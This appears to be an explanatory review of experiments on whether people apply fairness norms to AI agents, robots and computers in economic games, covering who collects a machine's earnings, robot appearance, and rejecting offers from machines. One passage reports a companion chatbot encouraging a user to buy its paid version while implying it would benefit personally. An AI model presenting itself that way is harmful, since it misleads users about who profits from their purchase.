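# Do human fairness judgments change when the affected parties are AI agents?

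## What would it mean to treat an AI agent fairly, and how is it measured?

Behavioural economists study fairness by watching what people do with money. Many people share with a stranger when they could keep everything, and many reject a very low offer even though refusing costs them money. For decades, experimenters have also run these tests with a computer in place of the stranger. Their findings are now relevant to AI agents, which are software systems that make decisions or receive resources in their own name or for someone else.

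Do the fairness rules that people apply to one another carry over to an AI agent, and how far does that depend on whether the agent is working for someone? At a research institute, for example, a scheduling program might divide each night's hours on the only computing cluster between staff and AI agents that run experiments. Some agents work for a colleague who will read the output in the morning, while others follow a standing instruction and nobody in particular is waiting for the result. If a doctoral student and an agent each need sixty hours and the cluster has a hundred, an even split leaves both jobs ten hours short. Putting the student first seems natural unless the agent works for another doctoral student, because the scheduler would then be ranking one student above the other. If nobody is waiting for the agent's output, it is unclear that anyone loses when the agent gets less.

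Fairness between people presupposes that each of them can be better or worse off, and most people doubt that this is true of machines. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) describes a survey of 299 people in which agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for humans. However, agreement that machines behave as if they desired money, because someone programmed them that way, averaged 65. Experimenters can study how people treat machines without settling whether machines can be better or worse off. They put people in the same situation with either a human or a machine opposite and look for a difference in behaviour. This can show whether people treat the two alike, but not whether they should.

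### Four games

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives, say, $10 and decides how much to give a second person, who has no influence over the split. The dictator keeps the rest. Between humans, the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Roughly a third of dictators give nothing, and a fifth split the money evenly. Giving falls by about half when not even the experimenter can see who gave what, so people seem to give partly to look generous.

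Unlike the dictator game, the ultimatum game lets the recipient reject the division. A proposer offers a split of the $10, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take $1 over nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers more often. *Why Social Preferences Matter* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002), a review, puts the chance of rejection at 40 to 60% for offers below a fifth of the total. Proposers also offer more than dictators give, which suggests that fear of rejection explains some of their generosity.

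People will give up money for fairness, but less readily as the stakes rise. Fehr and Fischbacher describe this willingness as generally robust, even with two or three months' wages at stake. But *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes an experiment with 916 people in north-east India in which the sum ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the top being about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less willing to reject low offers. The pooled results of Oosterbeek and colleagues point the same way.

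In the trust game, a trustor with $10 sends some of it to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent. If the trustor sends $5 and the experimenter triples it, the trustee has $15 and may return any part. The trustor ends with $12.50 if the trustee returns $7.50, and with $5 if the trustee returns nothing. *The determinants of trust*, based on large representative samples in six OECD countries, reports that trustors sent 6 of their 10 units on average and that trustees returned 34% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the transfer, the trustor breaks even if the trustee returns one third. The usual figure for the amount sent, about half, comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It also found that the amount sent depends on whether the counterpart is simulated, an early sign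 that a machine partner changes how people play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used payoffs of 500 points each if both cooperate and 200 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 600 and the cooperator 90. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (600 against 500, or 200 against 90), but 49% of students and about 60% of online workers cooperated. Across eight versions of the game, the cooperation rate ranged from 28 to 64%, and the most robust pattern was that people cooperate more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is larger. A cooperation rate therefore means little without its payoffs. The machine penalty is the amount by which people cooperate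 less with a machine than with a person. To measure it, an experimenter has to keep the game the same and change only the partner.

### Three ideas of fairness

Several motives could lie behind these choices, and they make different predictions once a machine sits on the other side.

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt define inequity aversion as a dislike of outcomes a person perceives as inequitable, strong enough that the person will give up some money to make the outcome more equitable. It includes behindness aversion, the dislike of having less than the other party, and aheadness aversion, the dislike of having more. They assume that each person dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead.

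Reciprocity means giving something up to reward kind treatment or to punish unkind treatment. Fehr and Fischbacher separate it from altruism, which is unconditional kindness, and from tit-for-tat in repeated dealings, where people return favours because they expect to profit later. A reciprocal person responds even when there is nothing to gain. What counts as kind depends partly on the intention behind an act. An unequal split is just as unequal when a program proposes it, but if the program has no intentions, there may be nobody to punish. So a responder who rejects $1 from a person but accepts it from a program looks more like a reciprocator than like someone who dislikes unequal outcomes. This inference is uncertain, because the responder may also not mind getting less than a program.

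Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian cares about how badly off each party is, not about the gaps between them in themselves. Suppose the scheduler must choose among three ways of running the night's queue for two researchers, Ana and Ben, and an AI agent. The figures are completed jobs, and the totals differ because some users complete more jobs with an hour than others.

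| Division | Ana | Ben | AI agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Raised floor | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| Highest output | 8 | 14 | 1 | 23 |

Someone who cares only about equality picks the level division, even though all three parties complete more jobs under the raised floor, while someone who cares only about the total picks the division with the highest output. Compared with the highest-output division, the raised floor gives Ana and Ben seven fewer jobs between them and the agent five more. A prioritarian therefore prefers the raised floor if a job for the agent, which has only one under the highest-output division, counts more than 1.4 times as much as a job for either human.

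All of this assumes that the agent's jobs count. If its column is removed, the highest output is better than the raised floor for both Ana and Ben, including whichever of them is worse off, so the prioritarian now agrees with the person who cares only about the total. The prioritarian is applying the same principle to a shorter list of parties. Much of the disagreement over fairness toward AI agents may likewise be between people who share a principle but differ over which parties it covers.

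In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants to test which of these ideas best describes how people treat each other. Few participants paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority lowered it when doing so was free. About half made sacrifices that increased inequality, provided the sacrifices were small and raised the total payoff. Charness and Rabin conclude that people mostly want to raise everyone's payoff, especially the lowest, which is closer to priority for the worse off than to equality. They add that their data do not refute inequity aversion, since people differ and some clearly have it.

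Another reason to look beyond inequity aversion in a case like the scheduler is that Fehr and Schmidt's version is self-centred. Each person compares their own payoff with everyone else's and does not care about inequality among the others for its own sake. The scheduler's designer has no job in the queue, so the theory is little help in predicting how the designer would rank the rows of the table. Charness and Rabin found that participants in their three-player games did care how money was split among other people.

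### Putting numbers on the motives

To compare treatment of humans and machines more finely than "shared" or "did not share", von Schenk and colleagues use a formula that extends one of Charness and Rabin's. It describes a person choosing between two divisions of money:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other party's payoff

The weight *w* is the sum of whichever of these four numbers apply: α (alpha) if the chooser has less than the other party, β (beta) if the chooser has more, γ (gamma) if the other party has just behaved kindly, and δ (delta) if it has just behaved unkindly. All four are zero for a purely selfish person.

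As an example with invented weights, suppose Dana has β = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and δ = −0.2, and can either take $10 and leave the other party $2, or take $8 and leave $6. Dana is ahead in both cases, so with no history between them *w* equals β, which is 0.3. The selfish option scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and the generous one scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, so Dana narrowly prefers the selfish option. If the other party has just done Dana a good turn, γ raises *w* to 0.4, the scores become 6.8 and 7.2, and Dana chooses the generous option. After a bad turn, δ lowers *w* to 0.1, and Dana chooses the selfish option, 9.2 to 7.8.

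The weight also determines how much someone who is ahead will pay to give the other party one dollar more. The maximum is *w* / (1 − *w*) dollars, which is 43 cents at a weight of 0.3 and 67 cents at 0.4. The generous option costs Dana 50 cents for each dollar it delivers, so Dana chooses it at 0.4 but not at 0.3, and a kind act is enough to change the choice. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate that β is close to zero for machines whose earnings reach nobody. If β falls to zero when the other party is an AI agent, Dana is only comparing $10 with $8.

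Alpha works the same way when a person has less than the other party. Suppose Dana has α = −0.1 and must choose between $5 with $9 for the other party, and $4.80 with $6 for the other party. The scores are 4.60 and 4.68, so Dana picks the second option, giving up 20 cents to reduce the other party's payoff by $3. The sign of α differs between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Fehr and Schmidt subtract α times the shortfall from a person's own payoff, so a positive α in their model means the same as a negative weight here. Their β needs no conversion, because own payoff minus β times the lead rearranges into the weighted sum above.

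These weights can't be estimated from a single decision. Von Schenk and colleagues had each participant make 30 choices between pairs of divisions, allowed for some randomness in every choice, and found the weights that made the observed choices most likely. To estimate gamma and delta, they had the other party move first, either accepting a fixed division or letting the participant choose. Letting the participant choose counted as kind if the fixed division would have been better for the other party, and unkind if it would have been better for the participant. They acknowledge that because every first move was either kind or unkind, never neutral, any general goodwill affects the estimates of both gamma and delta.

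### The parts an AI agent can play

Which weights matter depends on the AI agent's role in the experiment. When the agent is a recipient, it gets whatever a dictator gives it, and only alpha and beta matter. It is a victim when a person takes its money or defects when it cooperates. When it is a proposer, a person can reject its offers, so reciprocity also matters. Results are harder to interpret when the agent is the responder, because a low offer may show only that the proposer expects a program to accept it.

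An AI agent can also play the game on behalf of a person, the human beneficiary, who collects its earnings. The payoff rule is what researchers do with the machine's earnings and what they tell participants about them. Depending on the rule, $5 given to the machine may go to a stranger or to no one. If it goes to a stranger, people who share may be treating the stranger fairly without considering the machine. They may also give less than they would face to face, because the machine makes the stranger feel more distant.

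What it means to treat an AI agent fairly is a separate question from whether people accept an AI system as the judge of what is fair among humans. It is also separate from how language models behave as players in economic games, which Polachek and colleagues tested by making ten models dictators and proposers.

### Money, opinions, norms and spectators

Experimenters usually have people play the four games for real money. A major advantage is that participants who share with an AI agent give up money, rather than just saying they would. But their choices don't show their motives. Charness and Rabin point out that a person who rejects a low ultimatum offer both reduces inequality and takes revenge, and the game alone cannot separate the two. Some choices have no fairness motive at all. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 3 to 5% of choices were generous even when nobody received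 the machine's money and sharing would not have raised the total. The researchers attribute these choices to confusion or a wish to look good in front of the experimenter. Generosity toward machines therefore needs to exceed this rate before it counts as evidence of kindness.

Stated judgments are answers to questions such as "how many hours should the agent get?". They cost little to collect and can cover cases that researchers cannot stage in a laboratory, such as a hospital dividing access to a scarce machine between patients and software. But respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and von Schenk and colleagues warn that what people say they would do with machines does not always match what they do once money is involved. A survey that finds broad goodwill toward AI agents therefore does not show how much money people would give up to act on it.

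Norm elicitation is designed to measure shared rules separately from private preferences. The researcher describes an act, such as a user taking all hundred hours and leaving the agent none, and asks participants how socially appropriate it is. Participants earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to guess what others think. If the ratings agree, there is a norm, and if they vary widely, there may be none yet, which would be useful to know about a party as new as an AI agent. The method cannot show that people obey the norm or privately approve of it.

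A spectator judges or makes a division in which their own money is not at stake. In the stronger version, the division is real and other people's earnings depend on it. Using spectators removes self-interest from the answer, which no dictator game can do, and puts participants in roughly the same position as the scheduler's designer. But this method cannot measure how much a person would give up for the division they recommend. A spectator who awards the agent fifty of the hundred hours may award it none when their own job is in the queue.

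## Do people share with an AI agent, and does it matter who gets the money?

People share money with machines, but less than they share with other people. How much they share depends mostly on whether a person collects what the machine earns. The best evidence comes from an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, who gave all participants the same kind of choices and changed only the description of the other party and its money.

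### What happens to the machine's money

Before running their own study, von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments in which people played games with a machine. In 132, the researchers didn't tell participants where the machine's earnings went. In 14 they told participants that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. Only the remaining nine had a human beneficiary. Seven paid a person who had no part in the game (a "token player"), and two paid the algorithm's programmer.

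The meaning of a choice depends on who gets the money. Suppose Dana is dividing $10 with a program. If a stranger collects the program's share, keeping all $10 leaves the stranger with nothing. If nobody collects it, keeping all $10 hurts no other participant, and a gift only saves the researchers money. If Dana does not know which rule applies, an experimenter cannot tell from a small gift alone whether Dana cares little about machines or thinks there is no one to give to.

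Outside the laboratory, the money usually goes to the company that runs the machine, but users may not hear about it. Von Schenk and colleagues give two examples from 2023. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged a user who asked about buying its paid version to do so, and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT avoided a direct recommendation and told the user that it would not benefit personally, but did not explicitly say that OpenAI would earn the money. A user could finish either conversation without thinking about a human beneficiary.

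### The same choices under six descriptions

Von Schenk and colleagues recruited 1,198 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. 899 of them made decisions, and the others only received money. The researchers paid out one of each decision-maker's 30 choices, picked at random. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money, and the researchers counted it as generous when participants picked the one that was worse for them. In each treatment, about 50 people played the dictator game and about 100 played the version in which the other party moved first.

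One group played with another person. The other five played with a machine and were told different things about its earnings. One was told that an uninvolved person received the money, another that the programmer did, a third that the machine kept it, and a fourth that nobody got it. The fifth was told nothing about the earnings. The programmer was one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget. When the machine had to move first, it used an algorithm that the researchers had trained on the choices of human first movers. The machine made no decisions in the dictator game, so the treatments there differed only in a few lines of instructions.

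The last column of the results table shows the most an average participant would pay to give the other party one pound more. It is calculated from beta, the weight that applies when the participant has more money than the other party.

| Other party, and who gets its money | Generous choices | Beta | Would pay per £1 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, who keeps it | 29.9% | 0.35 | 53p |
| A machine; an uninvolved person gets it | 24.3% | 0.24 | 32p |
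| A machine; its programmer gets it | 23.5% | 0.25 | 33p |
| A machine; participants learn nothing | 14.5% | about 0 | 5p at most |
| A machine, which keeps it | 13.4% | about 0 | 5p at most |
| A machine; nobody gets it | 9.4% | about 0 | 5p at most |

Generosity fell by about six percentage points when the person was replaced with a machine that earned money for a person. It fell by another 10 to 15 points when no person received the money. So in this experiment, who got the money mattered more than whether the other party was a machine. The percentages pool the two games, but the pattern also appears in the dictator game alone. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, a project summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people in that game were almost twice as willing to share when a token player collected the money as when they had no information.

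The six-point drop still needs explaining, because a person received the money in all three of the top rows. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the beneficiary may have felt more distant with a machine in the middle. Or some participants may have doubted that the researchers would really pass the money on, which would lower sharing even among people who cared just as much about the beneficiary. Either way, the difference is modest, and people mostly treated the beneficiary as someone whose payoff counted.

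It made no detectable difference whether the money went to the programmer, who had done some work for it, or to a stranger, who had done none. This is a little surprising, since people usually favour recipients who seem to deserve what they get. Perhaps that tendency was weaker here because a machine stood between the participants and the recipient. Von Schenk and colleagues also suggest that participants, who were recruited through Prolific, may have felt some loyalty to the token player, who came from the same platform, and that this cancelled out the programmer's advantage. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

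Participants earned only £2.23 on average for about nine minutes' work, and people tend to give away a smaller share when the stakes are higher. The comparison between treatments is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves.

### Why one weight stays put and the others fall

Beta fell to about zero when no human benefited, but alpha, the weight that applies when people have less than the other party, barely changed. Alpha was −0.07 toward a person and between −0.12 and 0.04 toward the machines.

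Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike earning less than a machine as much as they dislike earning less than a person. This makes psychological sense, because someone who resents earning £3 while a program earns £5 is unhappy about their own position, whether or not they think the program enjoys the money. Discomfort about earning more, however, depends on the thought that someone else has too little, so there is no reason for it when nobody collects the machine's earnings.

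But alpha may have stayed steady because it was close to zero to begin with. At −0.07, an average participant who was behind would give up only about 6p to destroy £1 of the other person's money. Participants who were behind showed no generosity toward a human, so they could not show less toward a machine. The estimates fit indifference nearly as well as they fit mild envy toward humans and machines alike.

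The reciprocity results need similar caution. In the human treatment, the weight rose by 0.13 after a kind move (gamma) and by 0.10 after an unkind one (delta). Von Schenk and colleagues were surprised that delta was not negative, since people generally punish unkindness. They read it as a sign of general goodwill toward the other player, which their design could not separate from reciprocity.

The other person's first move made little difference. A participant who was ahead put a weight of 0.35 + 0.13 = 0.48 on that person's payoff after a kind move and 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 after an unkind one, which corresponds to paying 92p and 82p respectively to give them £1. Most of the weight added to the 0.35 was there whether the move was kind or unkind.

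Both numbers dropped to around zero or slightly below when no human collected the machine's earnings or when participants had no information. Von Schenk and colleagues say that reciprocity disappeared. "Goodwill" may be a more accurate word, since there was not much reciprocity in the human treatment either.

This also helps explain an odd result in the token-player treatment. There the machine made the first move and a stranger who had decided nothing collected the money, yet gamma and delta did not differ detectably from those in the human treatment. That is what one would expect if these weights mostly measured goodwill toward whoever was going to be paid. If they measured gratitude and resentment in a strict sense, participants would have been thanking a bystander for something a program did.

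### Three types of participant

Averages can hide a lot, so von Schenk and colleagues also sorted participants into types, using a statistical method that finds groups with similar weights without fixing the number of groups in advance. Three types fitted the data best:

- 41% disliked being ahead and repaid kindness.
- 31% put a negative weight on the other party's payoff whether they were ahead or behind. The researchers call these people spiteful.
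- 28% were mildly altruistic or selfish. They shared little and did not respond to kind or unkind moves.

The share of each type depended heavily on who got the other party's earnings. When the other party was a person, 73% of participants belonged to the first type and 11% to the spiteful type. When it was a machine earning money for someone, the first type was still the majority, at 58% if the money went to the token player and 52% if it went to the programmer. The spiteful share rose to 41% when the machine kept the money and to 55% when nobody got it.

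The researchers assigned people to treatments at random, so there is no reason to think that more spiteful people ended up in the last group. The types describe how people behaved in a particular situation, and many of them would presumably have been classed differently had they played with a human. Von Schenk and colleagues note that having each person play with several kinds of partner would show this more directly.

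"Spiteful" is also a strong word for how people behaved when nobody got the money. When the more selfish division also leaves the machine with less, people who want the machine to have less make the same choice as people who don't care how much it gets. Von Schenk and colleagues report that only a small fraction of people in the treatments without a human beneficiary gave up their own money to destroy the machine's. Many of the people in the spiteful group were probably just taking the larger payoff because they saw no reason not to.

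### Convenient beliefs about where the money goes

People who learned nothing about the machine's earnings shared about as much as people who learned that the machine kept them (14.5% against 13.4%). After the game, von Schenk and colleagues asked the people who had learned nothing to write down what they thought happened to the money, and 41.9% answered that it went to no one.

Believing that the money went to no one would help players justify keeping most of it. To check whether playing had influenced the answer, the researchers showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play and had nothing to gain. Only 18.2% of them thought that the money went to no one. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the players had formed their beliefs in a self-serving way, by choosing an interpretation in which selfishness does no harm.

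The difference is large and statistically clear, but one reason to be careful with it is that the players stated their beliefs after making their choices. They may have believed all along that nobody would lose, or they may have chosen selfishly and justified it later. Both are self-serving, but only a belief held beforehand would explain why they shared so little.

The other reason is that 21.4% of the readers thought the experimenter kept the money, against only 3.8% of the players. "Nobody gets it" and "the experimenter keeps it" describe nearly the same outcome, since money that researchers don't pay out stays with them. Combining the two answers makes the groups much more alike, at about 46% of players and 40% of readers. The groups differed mostly in whether people mentioned the experimenter. Players could still have had a self-serving reason to leave the experimenter out, because it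 is easier to take money from no one than from someone. But a different research assistant coded each group's answers, and a small difference in how they treated vague replies could explain part of the shift between two such similar categories.

Even on a cautious reading, the result means that low sharing in the 132 experiments that gave participants no information does not show how people treat a machine they know is earning for someone. Similarly, if the queue in the research institute's scheduler lists an agent by number and does not mention the colleague waiting for its results, staff may well assume that nobody is waiting, particularly when they want the hours themselves.

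### Robots, with imaginary money and with real money

The machine in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues had no face or body, and people might be more generous toward something they can see. Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, tested this with photographs of 18 commercial robots, including a robot dog, a surgical robot, a vacuum cleaner and several humanoids. Their four studies included 451 students in India and the Netherlands. Each student saw all the robots one at a time, answered 12 questions about what each was like, and decided how much of ₹250 or €10 to give it.

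How much the students gave depended on how the researchers put the question:

- With imaginary money, students gave the robots 48% on average. The first study, with 222 students in India, and the second, with 84 students across both countries, produced the same figure.
- With real money, 70 students gave 35%.
- With real money and a preliminary question, "Would you like to give money to this robot?", 75 students gave 18%.

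In the last version, students gave something in only 39% of cases. The average over all cases was 18% of the money, so when students did give, they gave about 46% on average, which is close to an even split. The lower overall average therefore came from more students giving nothing.

Dev and colleagues conclude that giving to robots is robust and resembles giving to humans. They note that 35% is close to the human average of 28 to 30% reported by two large reviews of dictator games, though other estimates put that average nearer a fifth. None of their four studies included a human recipient, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The comparison is therefore between students who made 18 decisions about robots and a pool of experiments with different people, sums and procedures. Von Schenk and colleagues, who did include a human recipient and randomised who met whom, found a large difference.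 In the real-money studies by Dev and colleagues, students were told they would receive what they kept in one randomly chosen decision. The paper describes no rule for the robot's share, so these studies probably belong with the 132 in which participants had to guess it.

Students gave more to robots they found likeable, humanlike or suited to household tasks. Likeability mattered most, and the pattern held in every study. Students found the robot dog Aibo among the most likeable, and liked the spider-like Daisy and the surgical robot DaVinci much less. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a robot that looks friendly has no better claim to €5 than one that looks like a spider, though it may reflect social feelings towards robots. Most students also rated each robot immediately before deciding what to give it, and Dev and colleagues note that the ratings may have prompted them to judge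 the robots on those qualities. In the first study, however, about half of the students decided before rating, and their average gift was much the same.

An earlier study by the same three researchers makes this worry more concrete. In *Behavioral-economic Games with Commercially Available Robots*, de Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee (2024) asked 361 engineering students in India to divide an imaginary ₹250 (about $3) with robots. The students gave half on average, but they gave 31% to Cubelets, a robot construction toy, and 74% to Sophia, a humanoid with a lifelike face. No common idea of fairness requires giving a stranger three quarters of one's money, so the students seem to have been using the amounts to rate the robots.

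Appearance can also affect sharing when the money is real and the robot is in the room. In *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior* (de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues, 2019), students at Leiden University sat opposite a laptop, a six-legged robot, a robot with a head and large eyes, or a woman who was working with the researchers. Each student divided €10 in a dictator game and took home a fixed fraction of their winnings. The amount they gave depended on the other party's physical appearance, but not on how strongly each student tended to see human qualities in it. People may therefore respond to how a robot looks without believing that it has a mind.

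### Robots and rocks

If people give partly in response to the task rather than the robot, they should also give money to things that are not social. Avantika Dev tested this in four studies with Indian and western European samples, where the recipients were humans, robots, computers and objects such as rocks. The studies are part of Dev's doctoral thesis, *Human versus robot recipients in dictator games*, which was the subject of a session of IIT Delhi's *PhD Seminar* (2026).

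When giving cost real money, participants distinguished sharply between humans and nonhumans but treated robots and rocks alike, regardless of how social they seemed. This challenges the idea, known as Computers Are Social Actors, that people automatically apply social rules to any machine with enough humanlike cues. Dev concludes that the strong form of that idea fails when decisions are costly, but that a weaker form is still compatible with results from imaginary or very small stakes.

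Gifts to the non-human recipients clustered at nothing and an even split. Dev takes this as evidence that people first decide whether the rule about sharing applies. If they instead weighed how social each recipient was, their gifts would probably vary between those two amounts, and robots would get somewhat more than rocks. The two-step study by Dev and colleagues fits this account well, because most decisions were refusals and the remaining gifts averaged close to half. Students also tended to give something to every robot or nothing to any of them, as people following a rule would.

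The finding that students gave more to likeable robots is harder to reconcile with the thesis. The difference in design may explain this. Students who divide money with 18 robots in a row, having just said how much they like each one, will naturally compare them, but might not think about the differences without that prompt. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the differences in what the robots received reflect how students rank robots more than how they share with them.

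Dev also asked people to divide losses. They divided losses differently from gains, even when the other party was an object, which cannot lose anything. After modelling the choices, Dev attributes the difference mainly to a dislike of losing less than the recipient. This is the counterpart of aheadness aversion, and it is unexpected because von Schenk and colleagues put aheadness aversion at about zero for machines without a human beneficiary. Perhaps dividing a loss makes people think harder about who loses less. But since the pattern also appeared with rocks, it probably reflects habits about how to divide things more than concern for the recipient.

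Consistent with this, Dev's pooled analysis found that whether people shared at all depended on the recipient, which Dev links to a wish to avoid harm. Among people who gave, the amount followed the same pattern for every recipient, which Dev links to a dislike of inequality. At least for rocks, that second explanation may assume too much. People asked to divide something in two can give half because it is the obvious answer, without feeling that the rock would otherwise be badly treated.

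### Why give to a machine when nobody collects?

Some people give real money to machines that have no use for it. They may want to please the experimenter, they may be confused or acting from habit, or they may think the machine should have a fair share.

Experiments with robots offer good evidence that people give partly because the task suggests they should. A researcher who hands over €10 and asks how much of it to give to a robot hints that the robot should get some. When Dev and colleagues made refusal an explicit option, the average gift fell by half, and they accept that expectations created by the task probably inflated the earlier figures. The comparison is between different groups of students, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by chance.

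In a set of experiments in China, hints changed how much imaginary money people gave a robot. Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023), in *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, asked 74 people to divide 100 yuan with a human and with a robot. Without a prompt, they gave the human about 31 yuan and the robot 11 or 12. The robot's share rose to 34 yuan when participants learned that the recipient would publicly evaluate their decision, and also when they learned that a robot with too little money would go without maintenance and end up as scrap. Equivalent warnings about the human recipient made almost no difference.

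Chen and colleagues conclude that people think about morality and reputation without prompting when they deal with humans, but need a reminder when they deal with robots. That may be true, but each group had only 18 to 20 people, and nobody had to give up real money. Participants who were told that the robot would be scrapped could also have guessed which answer the researchers expected. The scrapping condition is still worth repeating with real money, because it supplied a reason why money would matter to the robot, which the other experiments with robots did not.

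Confusion is harder to pin down. It could simply mean that some participants misread the instructions and thought a person would get the money. *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) compared giving to humans with giving to a computer in three experiments. People who gave more to the computer also gave more to humans, which suggests that some apparent kindness between humans is not about the other person. Those who gave to the computer reported that they had acted as if they were playing with humans, which sounds more like a habit from dealing with people than a misreading of the instructions. An earlier conference poster, *Kindly Confused* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021), found that social characteristics predict cooperation with computers, and argued that this undermines any neat separation between confusion and kindness.

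If habit is the explanation, people who think less about their choices should treat machines more like humans. *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19* (de Melo, Gratch and Krueger, 2021) provides some evidence that they do. In the study, 186 people in the United States divided lottery tickets with humans and with computers, giving on average about 44% to humans and 38% to computers. The participants most affected by the pandemic offered humans and computers about the same. They also gave more intuitive but wrong answers on a short reasoning test, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for part of the smaller gap. Their stronger faith in technology accounted for another part.

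De Melo and colleagues did not set out to find this, and they did not manipulate how hard participants thought. They acknowledge that stress, education and income could each affect both the test answers and the gifts. Still, the result is consistent with Dev's view that withholding money from a machine takes a deliberate judgment. The study also limits how much of the giving can be explained by a wish to look good, because participants gave computers more than a third of their tickets when not even the experimenters could tell who had given what.

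The most direct test of fairness toward the machine itself comes from von Schenk and colleagues, who compared a treatment in which the machine kept its earnings with one in which nobody got them. Neither treatment had a human beneficiary, so any extra generosity in the first would have to come from the idea that the machine ought to have something. People chose generously 13.4% of the time when the machine kept the money and 9.4% when nobody got it. Even this four-point difference may overstate the effect, because participants who hear that a machine keeps its earnings might reasonably suspect that its owner will end up with them.

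## Do people reject an unfair offer from an AI agent as they would from a person?

Rejecting a machine's offer in the ultimatum game costs a person money, so it is a tougher test of whether people hold machines to the rules of fairness than keeping money from a machine, which makes the person richer. In most of the experiments below, people accepted low offers from machines at least as readily as low offers from other people, but in a few they accepted the machines' offers less readily.

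### The argument from intention

In 1995 the management researcher Sally Blount asked people for the smallest offer they would accept. They accepted less when a chance device picked the split than when it was chosen by another player who stood to gain. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* reports that in a 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues, people rejected unequal offers more often when a human partner made them than when a computer did.

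We would expect this if people reject low offers partly to punish the intent behind them. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), Sanfey and colleagues argued that a computer's low offer is less insulting because the computer lacks agency and intent.

The weights introduced earlier show how this could work. Suppose a proposer offers Dana $1 of $10. Rejecting leaves both parties with nothing and scores 0. Accepting scores (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 9, or 1 + 8*w*, so Dana rejects whenever *w* is below −0.125. Suppose also that Dana mildly dislikes being behind (α = −0.05) and resents unkindness (δ = −0.2). If a person made the offer, *w* is −0.25, accepting scores −1, and Dana rejects. If a program made it and Dana sees no unkindness in that, only α applies, so accepting scores 0.6 and Dana accepts.

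But someone with a stronger dislike of being behind, say α = −0.2, would reject the offer whoever made it, and such people seem to exist. Sanfey's participants also rejected many of the computer's unequal offers, although no human partner would have received the larger share. *No Fair! Ultimatum Game rejection rates for human-computer interactions* (Baker, Cabrera and Joy, 2014) describes preliminary data in which people gave up a real $2 rather than let an artificial agent "keep" the other $8. So intention may explain why people reject offers from humans more often, but it can't explain every rejection.

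More recent work supports the link between blame and punishment. *AI-induced indifference* (2025) describes four experiments with 2,425 participants, in which people blamed an AI less than a human for an unfair allocation. People who had received an unfair allocation from an AI were also less likely to pay to punish an unfair human in a later, unrelated decision. People who see no wrongdoer in the first case may be less angry when they reach the second.

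Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, explain the older finding differently. They think people adapt to their opponent and become more logical when they face a machine they regard as logical. They asked 100 people to rate how a decision-maker typically decides, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). AI averaged 8.35 and humans averaged 4.33. In a later experiment, participants played a single ultimatum game. They were offered ten cents out of a dollar, according to The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, and accepted more often if they believed the offer came from an AI.

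This is plausible, and they found that the belief statistically accounted for the shift in behaviour. But a person who thinks an AI acts on reason alone is also unlikely to take its offer as a slight. Both explanations predict people will accept the ten cents, so the result doesn't favour either one.

The opponent's behaviour matters as well as its identity. Hayashi and Okada (2017), in *Compound effects of expectations and actual behaviors in human-agent interaction*, had 73 students in Japan respond to 15 offers from a supposed human and 15 from a supposed computer. Programs made all the offers. When a program picked its offers at random, students rejected more of them if they thought they came from a human. When a program adapted to the students' answers, whether they thought it was a human or a computer made no detectable difference.

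Hayashi and Okada conclude that people fall back on what they expect of humans or computers when they can't make sense of an opponent's behaviour. But the reason may be simpler. The adaptive programs tended to settle on offers students would accept, so there were probably fewer bad offers where the label could affect their response.

### Results that do not fit

In 2025, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks reported the opposite pattern in a repeated ultimatum game. According to *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans, but were less likely to reject an AI's offer when it gave them the larger share. Niszczota and Antoniou add that participants reported more negative emotions after unfair offers from the AI.

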